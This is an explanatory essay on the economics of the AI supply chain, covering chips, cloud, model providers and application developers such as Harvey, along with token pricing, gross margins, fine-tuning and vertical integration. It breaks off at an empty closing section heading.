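# Foundation-model providers and the specialised developers that build on them: the industrial organisation of AI

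## What are the layers of the AI industry, and who works in each?

Industrial organisation is the branch of economics that studies how firms divide an industry's work, how they compete, and who has power over whom. An economist looking at cars might ask why a carmaker builds its own engines but buys its tyres, and what happens to the tyre company if the carmaker starts making tyres too. The same questions arise in artificial intelligence (AI), because most companies that sell AI products did not make the AI inside them. A few firms train large general models and charge others to use them. Many more firms turn those models into tools for lawyers, programmers, designers and other workers. Cloud companies own the data centres where most of the computing takes place.

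Foundation models are large, general AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, contrast them with the narrow models that came before. A bank might train a narrow model to predict which borrowers will default, but that model could not chat with a customer about a payment. A foundation model can do both, so the same one can underlie a legal assistant and a shopping app. A model provider trains foundation models and supplies them to others. A downstream developer adapts someone else's foundation model into a specialised module, which is a product or adapted model that does one kind of task and relies on a foundation model to do it.

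### One question, from the lawyer to the chip

Harvey, launched in 2022, sells an AI assistant to law firms and corporate legal departments. By September 2026 it had more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 3,000 customers, according to Ambrogi's *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026). Harvey and its Swedish rival Legora both built their businesses on language models they do not own, according to LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026).

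Suppose a lawyer at one of those customers uploads a long supply contract and asks whether the client may end it early. When Harvey's software forwards the question, it can add court documents, the firm's own files, case law and the lawyer's stored preferences, such as a liking for numbered lists, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Some of this material comes from other suppliers. Harvey's *Subprocessor List* (2026), a public register of the companies that handle its customers' data, includes the legal publisher LexisNexis and two firms that supply web browsing.

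Harvey then sends the whole package to a foundation model through an API (application programming interface), which developers' software uses to send requests to a provider's model and the provider uses to meter those requests for billing. The model produces an answer, and Harvey's software formats it for the lawyer. Engineers use the term inference for running a finished model to answer requests, as opposed to training it, which the provider did months earlier.

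Harvey chooses which model answers. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reported that the company at first relied on OpenAI alone, then added models from Google and Anthropic after finding in internal tests that different models did better at different legal tasks. Using several competing providers at once is called multihoming. It gives some protection against lock-in, where a developer stays with a provider because switching would cost too much.

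The model runs in a data centre, often one that belongs to a company other than the model provider. In an older customer story, Microsoft described Harvey running both its own software and OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to Harvey's *Subprocessor Update FAQs* (2025), when Harvey first added Claude, Anthropic's family of models, it reached them through Bedrock, an Amazon service that hosts models from several providers, and it reached Google's Gemini through Vertex, a similar Google service. By April 2026 Harvey also bought from Anthropic directly, but only for processing in the United States, and a law firm that keeps its data in Switzerland can still use Claude through Amazon or Google.

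The chips are at the bottom of the path. Answering a question of this length takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and specialised processors carry out many of them at once. 杨 writes in *Anthropic商业化加速* that Claude runs on Nvidia's GB300 chips on Azure, while Microsoft handles billing and identity checks.

Payments follow the same path, but take a different form at each step. Harvey pays for model use by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Providers charge one rate for the tokens a developer sends and a higher rate for those the model produces. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) from the price tracker ModelIndex. At those rates, if the contract, the case law and the instructions come to 60,000 tokens and the answer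 to 2,000, one call costs 48 cents for the input and 8 cents for the output. If the product makes ten such calls before it shows the lawyer anything, the total is $5.60.

The law firm doesn't see this metering if it pays a flat subscription. Judging by its revenue and customer numbers, Harvey earns an average of roughly $130,000 a year per customer, and it pays the model bill out of that. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, including the model bill. If a lawyer on a flat subscription asks twice as many questions, Harvey's costs rise but its revenue stays the same.

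Below the model provider, payments are no longer tied to individual questions. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure (Anthropic, 2025). Cloud companies must buy chips and construct buildings before users send any requests, and they recover the money only if enough requests arrive.

A developer can also pay the cloud company for the model. ModelIndex's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) recorded the same base price in November 2026 whether the developer bought Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Developers therefore choose a seller for other reasons, such as where they already keep their data. Where the work is done can also affect the price. For an earlier version of the model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable* listed a 10% surcharge on work that had to stay in the United States.

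### The four layers

The lawyer's question crossed four kinds of business.

| Layer | What firms there sell | How buyers usually pay | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | A finished product for a user | Subscription | Harvey, Legora, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| Models | Use of a trained foundation model | By the token | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI |
| Cloud | Computing power in data centres | By use, or through large advance commitments | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle |
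| Chips | Processors, memory and the machines to make them | By the unit | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, SK Hynix, ASML |

The chip layer is itself a supply chain. Nvidia designs processors, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them for it. SK Hynix, in South Korea, makes the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the circuits. One layer up, cloud providers rent out computing power from their data centres. Their customers include banks and retailers with no interest in AI, and the large providers were in this business long before they hosted foundation models.

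Developers get access to models in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on servers they control and sell access through an API. Other providers publish open-weight models, whose weights (the numerical parameters set during training) anyone can download and run under the terms of the licence. A developer that runs such a model on rented machines still pays a cloud provider for computing, but doesn't have to pay the model's maker for each token.

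The boundary between models and applications is the hardest to draw. ChatGPT is a finished product that millions of people use directly and the most visible form of a model that OpenAI sells to other firms. Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI*, cite it as their example of something that fits no single category.

Four is one possible count of the layers. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, treat training data as a fifth. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) starts with raw materials and energy and continues through telecom networks to the user's device, so it counts gas turbine makers as part of the AI industry. Michael Jacobides and co-authors instead divide the activities into the enablement, production and consumption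 of AI. The right count depends on the question. A government worried about electricity needs Rhodium Group's version. Four layers are enough to trace a request and its payment, because the provider gathered its training data long before the lawyer made the request.

Economists describe positions along such a chain as upstream and downstream. Goods and services flow down towards the final user, and payment flows back up. The terms are relative, so the same firm can be both. Anthropic is downstream of Microsoft when it rents computing from Azure, and upstream of Harvey when it sells Harvey the use of Claude. Much writing on AI calls everything built on a foundation model downstream, hence the phrase "downstream developer". Cen and colleagues add a midstream between upstream and downstream. For example, a hiring tool might use another company's model for summarising résumés, which is itself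 built on a foundation model. The hiring company may never deal with the firm that trained the foundation model.

### Firms that work in several layers

Google works in all four layers. Economists call this vertical integration, where one firm owns successive stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and rents them out through Google Cloud. It also trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine and office software. When Harvey sends a question to Gemini, Google can supply the model, the data centre and the chip. A developer that calls Claude through Azure relies on Anthropic for the model, Microsoft for the data centre and Nvidia for the chip.

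*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) mapped the world's 20 largest AI firms against the five BIS layers. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Nvidia were active in most or all of them, as were the Chinese firms Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Alibaba runs a cloud, trains the Qwen models and has its own inference chip. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix were active only in chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were leading model developers but sold little computing or cloud service to others, though both were adding capacity through partnerships.

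Frost and colleagues' map counts a firm as active in a layer if it sells something there or builds something there for its own use, so a company that designs chips only for its own data centres counts as a chip firm. They also made a stricter count for ten listed American firms, using a language model to read the business descriptions in the firms' annual filings and leaving out purely internal activity. On average, these firms worked in two of the five layers in the early 2000s and between three and four in 2020–24. The companies wrote the descriptions themselves, and a small sideline counts as much as a main business, so the figures measure how widely the firms have spread but not how much they sell in each layer.

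Application firms can also move upstream into the model layer. In August 2026 Harvey launched a model called Tenet, as 晨阳 (2026) reported in *估值超700亿的OpenAI“亲儿子”叛变*. Harvey built it by fine-tuning Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for a particular use, and it costs far less than training a foundation model from scratch. Harvey had previously worked with OpenAI and Microsoft to fine-tune OpenAI's models. It kept buying from established model providers after launching Tenet. Four weeks later OpenAI was presenting Harvey as a customer for GPT-6 Astra, so 晨阳's description of Tenet as a complete change of technical course goes too far.

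### Supplier, customer, investor and rival

OpenAI's Startup Fund was also an early investor in Harvey. OpenAI could therefore earn money from both Harvey's API fees and the rising value of the fund's stake, and it could still gain from the stake after Harvey began buying from OpenAI's competitors.

Microsoft and Anthropic have even closer ties. Under their November 2025 agreement, Microsoft sells computing power to Anthropic and offers Claude to Azure customers. Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to using Nvidia's chips. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) described the deal as a sign of how closely the large AI developers and cloud companies were binding themselves together while competing.

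Microsoft is also a customer of Anthropic. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, originally ran only on OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2025, with customers complaining about Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint, the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna proposed paying Anthropic for better models, which he later said was "heresy" at the time. Parekh (2026) recounts this in *AI: Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* and explains that Copilot now sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft itself. In July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that Microsoft was moving some features from both outside suppliers' models to its own.

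Anthropic sells features that let people use Claude inside Microsoft's Office programs, where it competes with Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft's internal data suggested in November 2026 that Claude was making little progress against Copilot there, according to The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office*, though Microsoft has an interest in that conclusion. Even if Claude won users from Copilot, Microsoft would recover part of the loss, because more use of Claude can increase purchases of Azure computing and the value of Microsoft's stake in Anthropic.

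With such overlaps, a firm that sells an input to a competitor could withhold it or provide a worse version to gain in the market where the two compete. Economists call this foreclosure. The customer is rarely helpless, and may itself supply other firms. LexisNexis provides legal content to Harvey and also sells its own legal software. LexisNexis (2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the suppliers for one of those products, Knowable Insights, and all three also supply Harvey.

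## How is a specialised product built on a general model, and what does it cost?

A foundation model can draft a passable contract on its own, but it has no access to the client's files, the firm's house style or last week's court rulings. Much of a downstream developer's work is supplying these. The methods range from writing a page of instructions to changing the model's weights, and many developers combine several. SaaStr's *The Builder’s Economy* (2026) summarises a mid-2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ of about 305 executives at software companies building AI products. It reports that 63% used retrieval, which looks up documents for the model to read, and 58% fine-tuned or otherwise customised a model.

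### From written instructions to retraining

The cheapest method is to write instructions and send them to the model with every request. The developer of a contract-review tool might tell the model to cite clause numbers and flag any notice period under 30 days, and might add a few sample answers. The developer supplies only this text and pays for it as input tokens on every request. At $3 per million tokens, 3,000 tokens of instructions cost 0.9 cents per request, or $9,000 over a million requests. The actual cost is usually lower because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache.

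A developer can easily move its instructions to another supplier if it holds them itself. Some developers had stored theirs with OpenAI, which scheduled that service to close on 30 November 2026 and told them to move the text into their own code, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching.

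A law firm's documents won't fit into a prompt, so the developer can use retrieval, in which software searches the documents and sends the model only the relevant passages. Typically the software cuts each document into passages and uses a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. The customer usually supplies the documents. The developer supplies the search software and the checks that keep one client's documents out of another's answers, and it pays for storage, indexing and the extra input tokens in each question. The same system can work with another provider's model, but embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so a developer that also changes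 its embedding supplier must process every document again.

A developer can extend a model with tools, which are functions such as searching a court database or running a program's tests. The developer lists the functions in the request, and the model replies with the name of one and its inputs. The developer's software runs the function and sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before. An agent repeats this loop until it finishes the task. The developer connects the agent to other software, limits what it may do without asking, and tests whether its work is right. The developer pays for the tokens in every round, plus any charges for the tools.

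A developer that wrote its own agent software can switch it to another provider's model after some adjustment, but one that assembled its agent in a provider's product can take less of its work elsewhere. OpenAI scheduled its Agent Builder to close on 30 November 2026 and directed users to two of its other products, according to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026). OpenAI's Evals platform, where developers tested model outputs, was due to close on the same day.

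Fine-tuning changes the model itself. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how this works through a provider. The developer cleans and uploads its data, and the provider trains the model on it. The provider then hosts the tuned model and keeps the weights to protect its foundation model. It charges one fee for training, usually by the volume of data, and another for inference. Preparing the data can take a lot of work. For the legal assistant CoCounsel, lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions. Because the provider keeps the weights, a developer could take its data to another supplier but not the tuned model.

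That gap matters more now that OpenAI is withdrawing the service. In 2025 OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses as the "tailored option", according to Tessl, a vendor of tools for coding agents. In May 2026 OpenAI told developers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. Under its notice, quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training until 6 January 2027, and each tuned model will keep running until OpenAI retires its base model. Tessl's explanation is that better general models reduce the need for fine-tuning. That is plausible for style and terminology, but a developer whose product depends on a tuned model will still have to rebuild it.

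The most extensive way to customise a model is to download an open-weight one and train it further, as Harvey did for Tenet. The developer supplies its own data and engineers who can run the training. It also pays for chips, typically by the hour, both to train the model and to run it afterwards, and a rented machine costs the same when idle. In return, the developer keeps the tuned weights and can move them to any cloud, within the terms of the licence. In ICONIQ's survey, 40% of companies used open-source models and 80% used licensed APIs, so at least 20% used both.

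Open-weight models aren't always cheaper to run. In Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which compared models that are now old, open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. At four times the tokens, a model with half the price per token costs twice as much to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also counted tokens in *The Price of Progress*, but their results were more favourable to open-weight models. On a test of advanced science questions, most of the best-value models at low and middling cost in November 2025 were open-weight, while closed models made the fewest errors.

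### What one more user costs

Once a company has written an ordinary program, serving another customer takes only a little storage and computing. Mature cloud software companies typically keep about 70% of revenue as gross margin, according to *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (祝颖丽, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet LatePost. But a developer that rents a model pays for it each time someone uses the product.

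Take an invented product with a subscription of $20 a month, and suppose that the model bill is its only direct cost. The gross margin is then:

(subscription − tokens used × price per token) ÷ subscription

| Case | Tokens per month | Price per million tokens | Model bill | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate use | 4 million | $3.00 | $12 | 40% |
| Break-even | 6.7 million | $3.00 | $20 | 0% |
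| Heavy use | 10 million | $3.00 | $30 | −50% |
| Heavy use, cheaper tokens | 10 million | $1.20 | $12 | 40% |

The developer loses $10 a month on the heavy user, who may well be the product's most satisfied customer. Use has risen to two and a half times its original level while the subscription has stayed at $20, so the token price must fall by 60% to restore the original margin.

A few heavy users can push the model bill above subscription revenue. Suppose 90 subscribers use 4 million tokens each and ten use 40 million each. Together they pay $2,000, but the model bill is $2,280, and the ten heavy users account for more than half of it.

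Developers can protect themselves from inference costs by capping use, charging for it, or sending easy work to a cheaper model. The January edition of ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026) described many companies sending most requests to smaller or fine-tuned models and only the hardest to the leading ones. The share of companies charging by consumption rose from 35% to 42% in the following six months, though subscriptions remained more common. SaaStr reports that only 15% of the companies that charge by consumption absorb the whole inference cost themselves.

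Free users add to the bill but bring in no revenue. If the invented product has five free users for every subscriber, and each uses half a million tokens a month, they add $7.50 per subscriber to the bill and cut the margin from 40% to 2.5%. In early 2026, Kuse, an AI workspace for documents, was gaining more than ten thousand users a day and giving each of them trial credit worth several dollars. Its founder, Wu Xiankun, told 祝颖丽 that he had deliberately limited growth, and that the team changed its prices repeatedly before the margin became slightly positive.

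### How many tokens a task takes

An agent can use millions of tokens on one job, far more than a person typing questions into a chat window. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had agents running on eight models attempt 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. The main reason is that the agent software resends the whole history in every round. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but this reason doesn't depend on the model.

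If each round adds 5,000 tokens of new material, such as a file the agent has opened, the first call sends 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000 and the fortieth 200,000. The total is 4.1 million tokens over 40 rounds, slightly more than the moderate subscriber in the table uses in a month, and 16.2 million over 80 rounds. If each round adds a similar amount, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, although Bai and colleagues call this growth exponential.

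Caching makes repeated input much cheaper. At the time of the experiments, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens for new input to GPT-5 and a tenth of that for cached input. With the same discount on a price of $3 per million, the 40-round task costs 60 cents for its 200,000 new tokens and $1.17 for the 3.9 million repeated ones. The total is $1.77 before output, compared with $12.30 at the flat rate. The flat $3 in the worked example therefore overstates what agents cost, and a developer should use the average price it pays. Even so, cached input was the largest cost at every stage of the work when Bai and colleagues broke down spending on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

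The cost of a task is also hard to predict. When the same agent attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Spending more didn't reliably improve results. Accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and in the most expensive runs the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Programmers' estimates of difficulty only weakly predicted token use, and the models' own forecasts were poor and systematically too low. One company in ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) budgeted ten cents a run for an agent, but the cost passed $1.50 as the agent retried and corrected its work. A developer that sells such work at a fixed price bears the risk of these overruns instead of its customer.

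### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

Tokens have become much cheaper. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that a quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. It also warns that the effective cost of using AI may still rise, because agents use many more tokens per task. In the worked example, an 80% fall would cut the price from $3 to 60 cents per million tokens. If the subscriber's use rose from 4 million tokens to 20 million over the same period, the bill would still be $12, and any further use would increase it.

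Developers also tend to move to better models, which can use more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach and colleagues combined test results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models offering the best value. But the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger and did more intermediate reasoning. Both can happen at once. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a small improvement in quality takes a hundred times as much computation, the best answer becomes ten times as expensive. A developer therefore saves money if it is content with last year's quality, but may not if its rivals offer the newest model. The evidence for falling prices is weakest in software engineering, where agents are heavily used, because the study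 had only 21 price observations there, too few to rule out that prices didn't fall at all.

A model with a lower list price can cost a developer more to run. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and found that this happened in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. Gemini 3 Flash was listed at 78% less than GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more across all the tasks. Reasoning models produce intermediate text, called thinking tokens, before the visible answer, and providers bill these tokens as output. On one competition maths problem that both models answered correctly, GPT-5.2 used about 1,000 output tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used about 12,300. When the researchers left thinking tokens out of the bill, 70% of the reversals disappeared. In a revised version of the paper that includes agent tasks, the share of reversals was 32%,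 partly because some models took ten times as many turns as others.

Low model costs don't guarantee a profit, because customers may stop paying. 祝颖丽's article describes a Chinese firm that sold AI-written academic papers for about 70 yuan each in 2023, when each cost 0.1 or 0.2 yuan to generate. By 2025 general chatbots could write long texts cheaply or for free, and the product's revenue fell to zero.

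### Where the margin figures come from

The gross margin most often quoted for AI applications is 25%. The figure comes from *State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Bessemer that divides successful start-ups into two groups. "Supernovas" reached about $40 million in annual recurring revenue in their first year of sales and had gross margins of about 25%, though often negative. "Shooting Stars" reached about $3 million in their first year and had margins of about 60%. According to *The State of AI 2025* (2025), a Bessemer partner's text of the same report, there were ten Supernovas. Later accounts apply the figure to other companies, and 祝颖丽 gives it as the average for 20 companies.

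The widely cited 25% figure comes from ten unusually fast-growing companies, many of which were giving up profit to win customers. Bessemer has invested more than $1 billion in AI start-ups and based its growth curves on its own portfolio. It stands to gain if other investors accept thin margins as a normal trade-off for fast growth.

ICONIQ's surveys cover many more companies. In December 2025 it polled about 300 executives, mostly at American firms with less than $100 million in revenue. Average gross margins on application products were 33% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, with 45% projected for 2026, according to Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026). The 40% in the worked example is close to the 2025 average. ICONIQ later reported margins of 45% in 2025 for all AI products, including infrastructure, and projected 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027.

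SaaStr concludes from these numbers that the panic over margins has ended. The improvement up to 2025 is encouraging, but most of the rise is what executives project for their own companies. ICONIQ also invests in the sector and discloses that some of the companies in the report are in its portfolio. SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI* reports a less encouraging result from ICONIQ's January survey. As products grew, inference rose from 20% to 23% of spending, while staff costs fell from 32% to 26%.

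The margins founders report vary far more than the averages. Wu told 祝颖丽 that he had seen office agents with margins of −200% during rapid growth, and better ones with margins between zero and 10%. The supplier of the video model Seedance 2.0 charged one yuan per second of video and gave little discount for volume. Makers of apps built on it normally earned margins of about 30% on paying users.

Some of the variation in gross margins comes from accounting choices. The search company Perplexity reported a 2024 gross margin of about 60%, according to 祝颖丽's account of reporting by The Information. It had recorded about $33 million of computing and network costs, mostly for free and trial users, as research and development. If those costs are counted as the cost of serving customers, the margin was negative. Cursor, a coding tool, had a gross margin of −23% in the quarter to January 2026 before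 counting free users, and about −31% after including them.

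## Why do general models and specialised products often come from different firms?

A developer with a negative gross margin, as Cursor had in the quarter to January 2026, has a reason to want its own model. Model providers also have a reason to sell finished products, since users pay more for a legal assistant than for the tokens it uses. Yet most specialised products run on another company's model, mainly because of cost.

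### One model, many uses

Training a model is a fixed cost, which the provider pays once however much the model is used. Suppose that training a competitive model costs $1 billion. A company with Harvey's 3,000 customers would have to recover about $333,000 from each, roughly two and a half times what Harvey's average customer pays in a year, and it would soon have to train a replacement. If the same model served 20 fields of that size, each customer's share would be under $17,000. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) traces the foundation-model approach to such economies of scale. It adds that application designers, by contrast, want to depend on large models as little as possible because they are expensive to run.

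Pooling data can also help a model learn. Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, shows that estimating three or more unrelated quantities using all the data together can give a lower expected total error than estimating each one separately. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, offer this as a theoretical basis for training on all sorts of data at once. They note that the result ignores the cost of computing and assumes that the data are safe to learn from, when some may be private and some may have been planted to mislead the model. The result also covers only the total error, so a general model can still do worse on tax law than one trained on tax law alone.

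A general provider can't easily acquire knowledge of each kind of work. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) compares where general and specialised investments can be reused. A provider that makes its agents better at planning can sell the improvement to accountants, lawyers and hospitals alike. A system for documenting audit evidence takes years of work with auditors and regulators to develop, and a hospital can't use it. Only a firm that serves auditors therefore has much reason to pay for it.

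Two firms can divide the work this way only if they don't have to consult each other over every change. Modularity means dividing a product into parts that separate teams can develop independently and then assemble. The API makes this possible, so Harvey can redesign its screens and OpenAI can change its chips without telling each other.

But the API fixes the form of a request, not the quality of the answer, so a developer has to test its product again whenever the model changes. A carmaker, by contrast, can specify a tyre's size and load rating in advance. Developers that build inside a provider's platform are also less independent. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) calls these arrangements captive and predicts that firms behind the leading edge will prefer to stay in them.

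### Why both sides invest too little

Economists call steam engines, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. AI has all three of the defining features that *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists: use across many industries, continuing improvement, and complementary inventions in the industries that adopt the technology.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg analysed in 1995 how firms' incentives to invest interact when different firms make a general technology and its applications. For example, a better model makes it more worthwhile to build a product for lawyers, and a better product increases demand for the model, which makes the model more worthwhile to improve. But each firm considers only its own profit when it decides how much to invest.

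Suppose an upgrade would cost a provider $10 million, raise its own profit by $6 million and raise developers' profits by $7 million. The industry would gain $3 million after the cost, but the provider would lose $4 million, so it doesn't make the upgrade. Likewise, a developer won't spend $4 million on a product that would earn it $3 million, even if the extra model use would bring the provider another $2 million. A higher API price doesn't solve the problem, because it would let the provider keep more of the gain from its upgrade but leave the developer with less of the gain from its product.

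Developers in different fields also depend on each other. A successful legal product gives the provider more revenue and a reason to improve its model, which makers of design software can then use without having paid for the legal product. Each field therefore gains if another goes first. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj warned in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024) that a few firms' control of the models could weaken developers' incentives further. Until then, AI had mainly affected fields that were already digital, such as search and advertising, and its spread to farming or construction would depend on costly changes in those fields.

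### What one owner can do better

A firm that owned both the model and the products would count both gains, so it would make the $10 million upgrade. It could also avoid charging two markups, one on top of the other.

Suppose that users will buy Q = 100 − P units of a product at price P, that running costs are zero, and that one provider supplies one developer, neither of which has rivals. The developer pays the provider w per unit and earns (P − w)(100 − P). It earns the most by setting P halfway between w and 100, so it sells (100 − w)/2 units. The provider can predict this, so it chooses w to maximise its own earnings, w(100 − w)/2, and sets w at 50. The developer therefore pays 50 per unit and charges 75.

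| | Separate monopolists | One integrated firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price the developer pays | 50 | – |
| Price users pay | 75 | 50 |
| Units sold | 25 | 50 |
| Provider's profit | 1,250 | – |
| Developer's profit | 625 | – |
| Total profit | 1,875 | 2,500 |

The two firms earn less together than one firm would, and users pay more. When the developer raises its price above 50, it ignores the 50 that the provider loses on each lost sale. Economists call this double marginalisation.

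Firms can avoid the double markup without merging. The provider could supply the model at its running cost, which is zero here, and charge the developer a fixed fee. The developer would then charge users 50 and take in 2,500, and any fee between 1,250 and 1,875 would leave both firms at least as well off as before. Competition among developers would also remove the second markup. If many of them sold the same product, they would drive its price down to the 50 they pay the provider, and the provider would earn 2,500. Model providers have rivals too, so the loss from double markups in AI is probably smaller than in the example. An integrated provider may also disadvantage the developers it still supplies, which *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models as foreclosure by means other than price.

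Owning the product can also give a provider better information. Azoulay and colleagues describe a loop in which users' corrections improve the model and the better model attracts more users, though they thought it was too early to tell how strong this effect would be. A provider that only sells API access learns less. According to Hydari and Muzaffar, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude business customers' inputs and outputs from training by default. But a firm that controls the product can still see where tasks fail and which answers users accept or revise.

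Integration narrows a developer's choice of models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer that adapts one provider's model, gets better at working with it, and can later switch to a newcomer's. If the developer and the first provider merge, the fee between them disappears, so the merged firm adapts the model more thoroughly and learns more from doing so. But it is then committed to that model, even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises joint profits and benefits users when experience with one model is valuable enough, but it can lower profits and harm users when that experience has little value.

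Developers commonly switch models to get a better one, but Xu and colleagues leave this out by holding model quality fixed. A merger with OpenAI could have kept Harvey from adding Google's and Anthropic's models. But a firm that owns models can still use those of other firms, as Microsoft does when it trains models for Copilot and buys others from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Firms may also integrate to protect themselves from their suppliers. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms take on activities themselves when arranging them through the market would cost more, counting the cost of dealing with a supplier's opportunism. *The Likely Impact of AI on Vertical Integration* (2025), a business historian's blog post, retells the standard example. General Motors (GM) bought car bodies from Fisher Body under a long-term contract. When demand for closed cars surged in the 1920s, GM came to depend on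 Fisher, which had little incentive to build plants near GM's and allegedly used GM's dependence to overcharge it. GM bought the company. Some historians dispute the details of this account. A developer whose tuned model is hosted on a provider's servers faces much the same risk.

The post nevertheless predicts that AI will split up more firms than it joins, because software makes it cheaper to find suppliers, write contracts and check the work. The exceptions include healthcare and defence, where liability gives firms a reason to keep work in-house, and AI infrastructure providers, whose advantages in data and learning compound. Evolutionary economists add that the balance between integration and specialisation can change as an industry matures.

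### Who profits from an invention

A division of labour that works well for an industry can still leave one firm with most of the profit. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, Teece argues that who profits depends on whether the inventor can keep others from copying the invention and on who owns the complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and repair services, that turn it into something customers will buy.

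Teece calls an inventor's ability to capture the profits from its invention appropriability. It is high when the invention is tightly protected, like the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and low when anyone can use it, like the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method. Inventors also need complementary assets, such as factories and repair shops. A factory that can make any running shoe is generic, so an inventor can hire one of many. Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops equipped for it depended on each other, so Teece calls them cospecialised. An inventor with tight protection can safely rely on contracts for generic assets. If protection is loose, the inventor should try to own the specialised assets it needs, because their owners may otherwise take the profit.

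The British company EMI learned this with the CAT scanner, which it introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide, and competitors could take the machine apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare already knew how to sell and service medical equipment. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. In 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, another company had to rescue EMI.

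Azoulay and colleagues asked Teece's questions about generative AI. They found that patents offered little protection, since Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Secrecy worked better, because a provider can withhold its weights and because much of the skill in training a model is hard to write down. But secrecy is imperfect, because engineers change jobs and files leak. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's Llama leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, 30% of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups built on Llama or its direct descendants.

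Azoulay and colleagues concluded that secrecy wouldn't keep competitors out for long but complementary assets might. The assets they listed were computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve models to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data and feedback from users. They predicted that a few large firms would control foundation models and confine newcomers to applications, as happened with smartphones. They thought a single "rogue" giant might loosen that control by making its models open. They named Meta as the candidate but doubted that it would keep releasing open models.

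### The 2024 predictions after two years

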